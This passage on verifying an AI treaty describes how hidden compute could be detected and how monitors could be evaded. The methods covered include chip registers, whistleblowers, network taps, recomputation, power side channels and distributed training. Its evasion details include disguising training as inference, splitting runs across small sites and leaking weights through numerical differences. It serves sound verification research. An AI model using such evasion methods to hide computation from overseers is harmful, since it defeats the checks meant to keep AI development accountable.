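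Orders for equipment could reveal a project before it draws any power. Google's site in Omaha has a building with seven cooling towers that can remove about 210 megawatts of heat, or 30 each. The hidden site would need 14 to 18 towers of that size, along with transformers for 550 megawatts and perhaps 200 backup generators. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private records could help expose such sites. But this equipment has many ordinary buyers, so the useful signal is a large combined order from a customer with no known data centre. China also makes most of this equipment itself, so foreign governments would see few of the orders unless the treaty gave them access to the suppliers' books.

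Building a data centre also leaves financial records. Epoch AI puts the cost of a large AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. The example data centre would cost about $16 billion, or about $5 billion if the chips were already in storage. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, and that governments compare these reports with customs data. American banks generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction, so these reports could arrive fairly quickly.

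Monitoring payments and shipments would work best against companies. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers spending on this scale by private buyers in market economies easy to detect. A government can pay from a secret defence budget through state banks and buy from state-owned firms, so there may be no independent bank to file a report and no shipment for customs officers to see.

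### Intercepted communications

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computer networks and recruit agents. These methods could expose a site of any size, even one that officials were still planning. The Institute for Progress recommended in August 2026 that American agencies prioritise finding foreign compute and learning how its owners use it, much as they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. It recommended this partly because governments may want a deal before the technical tools for monitoring chips are ready, and would then have to depend on their spies.

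Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how often this would succeed, and an intercepted order for more chips could be for a legal project. Access can also end without warning when the target changes its equipment or habits. Other countries may doubt what an intelligence agency tells them, but Baker and colleagues suggest that a small state in a treaty might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has a strong incentive to catch the other.

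### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects have many potential informants. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. Those lists probably leave out many of the builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants involved. Workers like these would know that an undeclared site existed, even if they didn't know what was being trained there. Insiders could therefore expose a project during construction as well as after it started.

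Baker and colleagues think that a fully implemented whistleblower programme could verify compliance on its own. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 research lists whistleblower protections as an easy first step that needs no technical research. American financial regulators offer a model, since they pay informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who had reported Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement in 2016. Paying only for reports that investigators can confirm discourages people from inventing them.

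A whistleblower in a closed state risks far more than losing a job. The state may watch their phone, computer and home, so an anonymous web form is not much use. Baker and colleagues propose that governments send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay equally long, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had reported something. Inspectors could show each employee the declarations about their own work, ask whether anything was wrong, and offer asylum.

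A government would not send people from a site it was hiding to meet inspectors. Inspectors could partly get around this by compiling their own list of researchers from publications and social media and asking to see anyone the government had left out. Builders and guards don't publish papers, though, and a state could choose staff who had never been prominent.

How well this works depends on how likely each insider is to talk. If n people know enough to report a project and each has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

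1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each of 300 insiders independently has a 1% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 95%. It falls to 26% if each insider's chance is 0.1%, and to 3% if it is 0.01%. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 14½ years under the ban before a defector exposed it, which suggests that the chance per insider can be very low. If 5,000 people knew enough to expose it, that is one such defector in 72,500 person-years. At that rate, a project with 300 insiders would have about a 0.4% chance of exposure each year.

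The Soviet Union had no foreign inspectors talking privately to its scientists and made it very hard to leave, so a treaty might do much better. But the Soviet case is still a reason not to infer the chance of a leak from the number of staff. Baker and colleagues concede that a major effort to divide up knowledge and secure loyalty might defeat the incentives for whistleblowers. Rahman goes further and rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private violators but low against states.

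Interviews would help get information from employees who don't intend to reveal any, because a group that has agreed on a false story may contradict itself under questioning. But a well-prepared state could rehearse its people. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

### Challenge inspections

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. In an afternoon, they can establish whether a building contains aluminium smelting pots, cryptocurrency mining machines or AI chips, which satellites might leave unresolved for years. The operator of a large site could not empty it in time. Half a million H100s in ordinary servers weigh about 8,000 tonnes, or 400 lorry-loads at 20 tonnes each, and the transformers and cooling towers would still be there after the servers had gone.

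Inspectors have to know where to go. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each conduct up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases, whose locations both sides had declared. If an AI treaty set the same limit, inspectors might have to choose from 200 buildings that analysts found suspicious, only one of which violated the treaty. Choosing at random, they would have a 9% chance of finding it in a year. Better leads from the other channels would improve those odds more than a slightly larger quota would.

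Governments may also hesitate to use their right to demand an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed any member to demand a challenge inspection since 1997, but no member did so in the first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself and may reveal a source. A fixed yearly quota that each side expects the other to use up, as in New START, makes each visit less of an accusation.

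### Many small linked sites

We have so far assumed one large site. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two alternatives: distributed training, which uses several clusters, and decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community. A government hiding a project would be more likely to use distributed training, because it could control who took part.

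In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Newer methods, the best known of which is DiLoCo, give each site its own copy of the model to train on its own share of the data. After a number of steps, the sites compress and average their changes. This reduces traffic so much that a connection of 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American household's download speed, could be enough. Training this way is less efficient, since the copies drift apart between averages and a small site can't hold a very large model.

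Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated a developer who trains for about two years across sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each, the most a site can have without registration under MIRI's draft. The last column of the table gives the compute that a single well-run cluster would need to train an equally good model.

| Compute target (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one cluster (FLOP) |
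|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The lower rows are the least certain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the simulation's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman is confident that distributed training can exceed the proposed limits, but much less confident about the exact cost above 10^26 FLOP.

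Satellites and power records are nearly useless for finding small data centres. A site with 16 H100s draws about 20 kilowatts, comparable to a busy restaurant kitchen. Rahman also expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because the volumes are ordinary and encryption hides the content. Capping everyone's bandwidth would place an extreme burden on the public and do little against a state.

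MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that a distributed training operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The paper argues that such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that no cheater could be sure every technician would keep quiet. Distributed training is also inefficient, so it takes more chips, and the larger number is harder to keep out of a register. Inspectors who found one site might trace its connections to the others.

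The argument is strongest for very large projects. Splitting 500,000 H100-equivalents into groups of 16 would take 31,250 sites. But in Rahman's simulation, a 10^26 FLOP training run needs fewer than 5,000 sites, and a 10^25 FLOP run needs 34. A cheater who wanted to finish in six months instead of two years would need at least four times as many sites. That would bring the largest run in the table close to MIRI's figure of tens of thousands.

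The number of staff also does not have to grow in step with the number of sites. Meta reported about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1-405B. At that rate, 4,706 sites with 16 chips each would have about 36 failures a day, which 12 technicians on duty could handle if each dealt with three. If setting up a site takes one person two days, 40 people could install them all in about a year. Landlords, electricians and neighbours would also see parts of the network, but for most of them that would be only a couple of servers in a back room. MIRI's draft allows anyone to own that many without registering them, so even an honest report of one site would not show a violation.

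Chip records are therefore the better hope. The largest run in the table would use about 75,000 H100s. It would be hard to hide that many chips if there were a good register, but not while a million chips worldwide remain untraced. Rahman rates a register with location checks as highly effective against private violators and moderately effective against states.

MIRI has also tightened its proposed definition of a cluster. Owners would have to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing speed was below the limit. This would stop a cheater from using slower chips with a lot of memory to hold a bigger model at each site. Rahman estimates that, under this rule, training an equally good model would take about five times as many sites, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

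The change doesn't affect the smallest violation in the table, because 16 H100s are exactly at the new limit. Two rooms with 16 chips each could still exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in two years, and the channels described here probably wouldn't reveal them unless somebody talked. The damage would be small for now, since anyone can already download models trained with more compute than that, but it would grow as algorithms improved.

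## Declared data centres: telling permitted computing from forbidden

Inspectors at a declared data centre know where the chips are but not what they are computing. They can't find out by looking at the racks, because a server answering customers' questions looks the same as one training a forbidden model. The operator could settle the question by showing them its models, code and customer data, but few companies or governments would reveal those to a rival. Inspectors therefore need evidence of how the chips are being used that doesn't expose this information.

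In the earlier example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s reports inference on an existing model and one approved training run. Inspectors can test that report in two ways. They can have the operator keep a record that it can't alter later, and check samples of it. They can also measure the chips' activity from outside and look for work missing from the record. They need both methods because power readings may not expose a false entry, and checking entries won't reveal work the operator left out.

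### Fingerprinting the traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps are ordinary equipment, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 of them to monitor its trading network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a complete checking system built around such taps.

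The inspectors receive only hashes. A hash is a short string, typically 32 bytes, that a standard formula computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data or find other data that match it. Once the inspectors hold the hashes, the operator can keep the data private but can't change the data unnoticed.

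In Cankaya's system, a customer's question would leave evidence as follows:

1. The question enters through a tapped cable and the answer leaves through it. The tap handles both as part of one long stream of bytes, without knowing what they are.
2. The tap computes a hash for each piece of the stream and sends the hashes to the inspectors.
3. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator can then confirm that only hashes left the building.
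4. The operator stores the data, with a list of what each piece was, such as a customer's answer or a file download.
5. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator has to deliver the matching data to an isolated audit room inside the data centre.
6. Computers in the audit room compare the data with the hashes, repeat the computation, and check whether the treaty allowed it.
7. Only the verdict leaves the room.

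Neither side would trust the other's computers in the audit room. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear inspection could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The audit room would therefore hold at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator's side, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All the systems would receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the room only if they agreed. The fast chips that repeat the computation wouldn't receive the operator's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip couldn't simply copy it.

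An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the three systems disagree, the record may be false or the equipment may be faulty, and someone has to investigate.

Taps on the outer cables make it hard to get a forbidden model out of the building, but they don't stop an operator from training one inside. To see the training, inspectors would have to tap the cables between the chips, which carry far more data. An alternative is to isolate the chips in small groups and tap the cables into each group. Cankaya thinks groups of a few hundred chips would be practical for inference. But a group of 300 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft, in only about 96 days.

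Inspectors could interrupt a forbidden training run by filling all the memory and storage of a group of chips with random data, then testing whether the data are still there. This would leave no room for anything else, so a half-trained model would have to be sent out past the network tap or be lost. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the chips' working memory and hours for their storage drives. Permitted work would also have to stop in the meantime.

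The system also works only if all data leaving the data centre passes through the taps. Guards and sensors would have to make sure that nobody adds a cable, carries out a drive or sends data by radio.

### Recomputing a random sample

Repeating all the recorded work would take about as much compute as the original, but inspectors can check a random sample instead, as with a register of chips. If a share f of the records hides forbidden work, and checking such a record always exposes it, the chance that n checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the records hide forbidden work, 300 checks again have about a 95% chance of finding one.

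| Share of work that is forbidden | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Checking 300 records works about as well in a set of a billion as in a set of a million. But each record should represent the same amount of compute. Otherwise an operator could put the forbidden work into a few very large records that inspectors would rarely pick.

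In the example data centre, 1% of the work is equivalent to 100 chips. Those chips would perform about 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, the most that MIRI's draft allows for post-training, and would take 290 days to reach 10^24. If inspectors made ten checks a day, they would find half of such violations within a week and 95% within a month, so they would almost certainly detect the 290-day run before it finished.

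If each check missed forbidden work one time in five, 300 checks would find it in 91% of cases instead of 95%. These figures also assume that honest records always pass. If one honest record in a thousand failed to match, 300 checks of a fully compliant operator would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

False mismatches are a problem because AI chips round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how the chips divide up the work. Reproducing an answer exactly in the audit room requires knowing the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was split between chips and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a small, 4-billion-parameter model in this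 way. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large commercial model exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Inspectors could accept near matches instead, but the operator could then hide data in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the example data centre would need about 46 days. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak through the taps until exact repetition works at scale.

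Checking a training run takes longer than checking an answer. If the operator of the approved 5 × 10^23 FLOP run saved 1,000 copies of the model during training, inspectors could start from one copy, repeat the training up to the next and compare their result with the saved copy. Repeating one stretch would take 100 H100s about three and a half hours. Repeating 29 stretches, enough for a 95% chance of detecting falsification if 10% of the stretches were false, would take about four days. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest operator might design code or data to pass such partial checks, and that researchers still need tests that would expose this.

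Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the audit room. They show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret data used in it. They are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, which normally takes well under a second. The slowness matters less if inspectors check only a sample of the work, since the same chip could produce 300 such proofs in 67 hours. But the largest models are many times bigger, and the usual proofs hide a model's parameters but reveal its design.

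### Evidence from the chip itself

Some AI chips can already report what software they are running. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware, as in the location checks. Inspectors compare the signed hash with that of an approved version. If they match, the approved software can log hashes of every model, program and dataset that the chip uses. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually have the smallest margin of error, since the chip has direct access to the computation.

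The inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. Chinese inspectors would rely on Nvidia, and American inspectors on Huawei. Neither side could rule out sabotage by examining the chips, because researchers have shown that changing the impurities in the silicon can compromise a chip without adding any components. Inspectors would also have to replace or separately monitor older chips that lack these features.

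FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that current versions of this technology are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the biggest models, whose parameters fill several terabytes of memory. They also give only limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, and a data centre's operator always has such access.

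### Measuring power from outside

AI chips have built-in counters for power use, temperature and activity, but the operator's software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones. Inspectors can avoid that problem by putting their own sensor on a power cable the operator can't touch.

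Energy use might seem to reveal how much computing took place. The trouble is that the energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, their precision, and the chip's voltage. Suppose a declared job could honestly use anything from 100 to 150 joules. An operator who does it for 100 has 50 joules left for hidden work, and the meter reading still looks honest. Ignoring changes in cooling and other overheads, the limit is

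hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) / lowest energy per hidden operation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on A100s. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a cautious upper limit, but one schedule they tested hid 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when they assumed that inspectors could repeat the declared work under the same conditions and imposed the strictest additional rules. If that figure held for H100s, the example data centre could still hide 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Energy readings are therefore quite useful alongside recomputation, though of little use alone.

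The pattern of a data centre's power draw can show what kind of computing is under way. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with them. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this beat as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs only two meter readings a second. Only one of eight ways to hide the beat worked, and its strongest form concealed up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small tests, the disguised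 training used 93–267% more compute to reach the same quality, so a hidden run would take roughly two to four times as long.

A 1% false-alarm rate every five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm per site every three years. But all the power readings were simulated, and the hidden run used 90% of the building's computing power. A run on a tenth of the chips would produce a much weaker periodic signal. Other machinery with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm.

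Power measurements taken closer to the chip reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. They took ten million readings a second, about a million times the rate of a typical building meter. Their program used five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that depends more on memory than on calculation.

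In tests, four ways of disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28–69%. When a detection program had learned from three of the disguises and was tested on the remaining one, it caught at least 99% of the recordings in three of the four cases, but only 48–88% in the other, depending on the model. An extra test for the parameter update raised that to at least 98%. A treaty could not rely on inspectors having the right extra test for a disguise they had never seen.

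### Kimpson's test on one chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a program that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 GPU that was idle, running a model, training it, or training it under one of five kinds of disguise. The program learned from some of the permitted recordings, and Kimpson used others to set its alarm threshold. These two sets of recordings together are called the reference.

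For every kind of disguise, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings, with an alarm whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, counting only the episodes that set off a new alarm.

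It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time, including when the alarm occurred. The chip ran inference for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms in that time, but the test was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

The results depended heavily on the reference. When the reference contained no idle time, the program sounded the alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Failures that raise no alarm are more dangerous than this obvious one. If the operator secretly ran training while the inspectors were making the reference, the program could treat hidden training as normal and stay silent. An honest mistake could have the same effect. In one test, idle time was among the recordings used to set the alarm level but not among those the program had learned from. The program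 then missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarm during permitted work, just as a working monitor would.

Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the program flags it. The working program flagged every window of such a job, and the one with the idle-time mistake flagged 0.17% of them. But in another test, a corrupted reference let well-disguised training through while the program still flagged ordinary training. The test job therefore has to resemble the cheating inspectors worry about. Inspectors also have to control what runs on the chip while they record the reference.

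An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The program reacted the same way to non-AI work and to a training run that threw away every update. An alarm would only be a reason to investigate, like an anomaly in a nuclear inspection.

### From one chip to ten thousand

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters. Llama 3.1-405B has about 2,400 times as many and took thousands of chips to train. A real data centre may also run dozens of models whose workload changes by the hour, and the reference would have to include every kind of permitted work. The signature drifted even on a single chip running a single model. In a rougher test, a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the recording it came from.

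At one false alarm per sensor every 8.8 hours, sensors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raised alarms together. If false alarms were independent, about 19 chips would raise one in any given minute, while a hidden run on 1,000 chips should set off hundreds. But a software update could make every chip look unusual at the same moment, and a patient cheater could use only a few chips at a time.

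Kimpson did not adjust any of the disguises in response to the program's alarms. A government would have months to practise on its own copy of the equipment and would use only the disguises that worked. The laboratory results are good evidence that training leaves a signal inspectors can measure, but they don't show how often inspectors would catch a state that had prepared for them. Nobody has yet published a test on a working data centre with thousands of chips.

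### When training consists mostly of inference

Most of these sensors detect differences between training and inference, and reinforcement learning makes those differences smaller. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so the chips do the same kind of calculation as when the model answers a customer.

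Generating the text that a model is then trained on can take up most of the chips' time. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. But generation is limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so the chip performs fewer operations per second than it does in training. If it performs a tenth as many, an invented but plausible figure, generation takes up 77% of the chip time. If the developer trains on only the best quarter of the generated text, the share rises to 93%.

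One data centre could generate the attempts for reinforcement learning while another did the training. Sensors at the first would correctly show that its chips were running inference, and sensors at the second would detect only the short training part. Gargiulo and Kulp's most difficult disguise also mixed small training updates into long stretches of inference, but neither they nor Kimpson tested reinforcement learning.

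Reinforcement learning also makes a cap on FLOP harder to apply. In the example where the developer keeps a quarter of the attempts, generating them accounts for 57% of the operations. If a treaty counted only the training part, a developer who reported 10^23 FLOP would have used 2.3 × 10^23 in total. If it counted the attempts as well, inspectors would have to distinguish generating them from ordinary inference, which they can't do with a power meter.

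Answers to customers leave the building, while practice attempts in reinforcement learning go to a grading program and then into training. Traffic records could show this difference if the taps covered the route that attempts take to training. Cankaya similarly argues for evidence that identifies every piece of work, because knowing only how compute was split between training and inference would not be enough to catch covert development. The working paper leaves open how large a hidden reinforcement learning project would have to be before it mattered.

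### What exists in late 2026

No one could install a complete system today. The table summarises how far each method has come.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps exist; the treaty version is a design with a software simulation |
| Recomputing inference | Prototypes work |
| Recomputing training | Research |
| On-chip features | On sale, but not secure enough against a state |
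| Building power meters | Meters exist; researchers have tested the analysis on simulated data |
| Current sensors on chips | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Work on smaller models, slowly |

The tap's software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. Specialised hardware should be far faster, and other researchers have built devices that do part of the job at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. A demonstration could use one server, one tap and one audit computer.

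Cankaya's target is for the complete system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The 10,000 H100s in the example cost about $300 million in 2025, so monitoring them would have to cost less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. Cankaya also wants a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months, built from parts already on the market and added to existing data centres. These are design goals, and nobody has yet shown that a system can meet them and also withstand attack by a government.

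The field of AI treaty verification is growing but remains small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya counted about 40 people at an early workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop in May 2026. That August, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) still described the people doing this work as a small group of engineers.

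Participants at AViD thought that many of the methods were not yet ready for large-scale use. They were most optimistic about proving which model a data centre is running. Companies have their own reason to want this, since it would also reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. A treaty that limits training needs proof of how a model was trained or how much compute went into it, which is further off.

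### Switching chips off

If governments want a treaty before these tools are ready, they can turn off the chips they can't monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the fallback whenever other checks leave too much doubt, and MIRI's draft also provides for it. Inspectors would disconnect the chips and continuously verify that they stayed off. As a last resort, they could shut down the whole data centre from a single point.

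Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying what they are doing. The 10,000 H100s can draw 7 megawatts when busy and should draw nothing when disconnected. A hundred of them running in secret would use up to 70 kilowatts, which would be obvious on a meter that should read zero. Inspectors would need no hashes, reference recordings or repeated calculations, and a reading above zero would be much harder to dispute than an unusual pattern in a busy server.

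The fallback of switching off the chips would stop permitted work too. Hospitals, companies and government offices that relied on them would lose their service, and the owner would be left with $300 million of idle equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only the method's technical feasibility, not the commercial and political obstacles. Governments could limit these losses by switching off only some of the chips. For example, they might keep inference running in small, isolated groups with taps and disconnect the large clusters best suited to training. Inspectors could let more of the chips back on as monitoring improved.

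Switched-off chips still work, however, so a state that expelled the inspectors could reconnect 10,000 H100s and reach 10^24 FLOP about three days after restarting them. Removing the chips or the cables between them would lengthen that time but also delay the return of permitted services.

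## What monitoring gives away and what states would accept

Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is breaking the rules will usually learn other things too. They might pick up a better training method, notice when the armed forces are using the chips, or find out which power line to cut in an attack. A government that expects its rival to exploit such knowledge may refuse inspections even if it is obeying the treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) considers this the main obstacle to arms control in general.

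### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an enemy

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that limited their arms equally could save much of that without changing who is stronger. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat. But a state could remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors, so something must make states unwilling to admit them.

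In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to prevent it:

1. Without a deal, the first state arms, and the second may respond with weapons of its own or an attack. This is costly, so a deal could leave both better off.
2. The first state will keep the deal only if the second is likely enough to catch it cheating. This sets a minimum level of monitoring, the transparency requirement.
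3. Monitoring also reveals information that would help in a war or an arms race. If it reveals too much, the second state gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum level, the security requirement.
4. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring satisfies both states, and there is no deal.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In simplified form, cheating doesn't pay if

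[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes work that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of having a deal, G is what success would gain the cheater compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of 1 for S, 6 for G and 0.1 for k, τ has to be at least 44% if λ is 10%, and at least 76% if λ is 15%. If monitoring that raised τ above 60% revealed more than the two states would accept, they could make a deal when λ was 10% but not when it was 15%.

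In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, however quickly a cheater could break out and however slowly others responded. Inspectors could watch closely enough to see any violation at once, so the other state would be no worse off than if it had never signed. But this assumes that signing doesn't slow the response, as it would if a leading state had disbanded its research teams.

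Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards, so spies could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, whom Britain refused partly because they would have seen that its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level".

Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. It was most protective of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. It had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

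The third period is the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept the same inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At a missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

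The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the trade-off has mattered in some very large arms races, but three cases are too few to tell how often it was the deciding factor.

### Secrets inside a data centre

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the easiest secret to steal in full. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model over an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection in about 22 hours. A follower that stole the leader's best model would erase a lead of six to nine months in a day, though it would still need chips to run the model.

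Training methods can leak even without a cable, because an inspector can remember them. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see all the training code, but the draft's low cap on training runs would limit the damage, since the monitored runs would be smaller than those both countries have already done. A treaty that allowed new frontier models would expose more valuable methods to inspectors. Plan A largely avoids this problem by making companies publish their research, but that also helps hidden projects.

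Monitoring could also expose military work. A sudden rise in activity at a defence ministry's data centre might warn a rival of an operation. Negotiators could exempt such sites, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran left out military bases where weapons-related tests had reportedly taken place. But 200,000 H100s at exempt sites could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Rules on AI in the weapons themselves would be even harder to agree on. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

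An attacker could use a register of chips as a list of targets. The register gives away little about the largest sites, because satellites can already see them. An inspector inside a site could learn more, such as which transformers or cooling pumps it can't run without. Plan A would deliberately leave data centres open to attack. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

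The same inspections would pose different risks to the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worse for a closed state, and for activities that share a site with other secrets. Far more is already public about American data centres than about Chinese ones, so the United States would learn more from inspections than China would. But American companies have better models, so they would lose more if inspections led to theft.

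### How fixing one problem can worsen another

Daley argues that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it starts. Both could keep developing AI, and a party would violate the agreement only by failing to declare a large run or to let the other monitor it. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories.

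Suppose the United States declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Chinese officials might work out from the records of chip use when the new model will be ready and how efficiently American engineers use their chips. If the United States withholds those details, China becomes less sure that the declaration is honest. China can use AI to extract more information from the remaining records, which would catch more cheating but also reveal more about the American project. Politicians who oppose the agreement can point to any remaining doubt and demand more access, which would again reveal details the United States wants to withhold.

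Methods leaked through inspections could make cheating harder to detect by shortening the run. The three hypothetical monitoring channels would detect 86% of hidden projects during a 290-day run on 10,000 H100s. If inspections gave the cheater six months of algorithmic progress, the run would take about 118 days, and the channels would detect only 55% of projects in that time. Restoring the 86% rate would require raising the combined monthly chance of detection from 19% to 40%.

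For this reason, better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreements easier, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. The more each check leaks, the stronger Daley's cycle would be. If the records contained nothing useful to a rival, states would have nothing to withhold and the cycle would never start.

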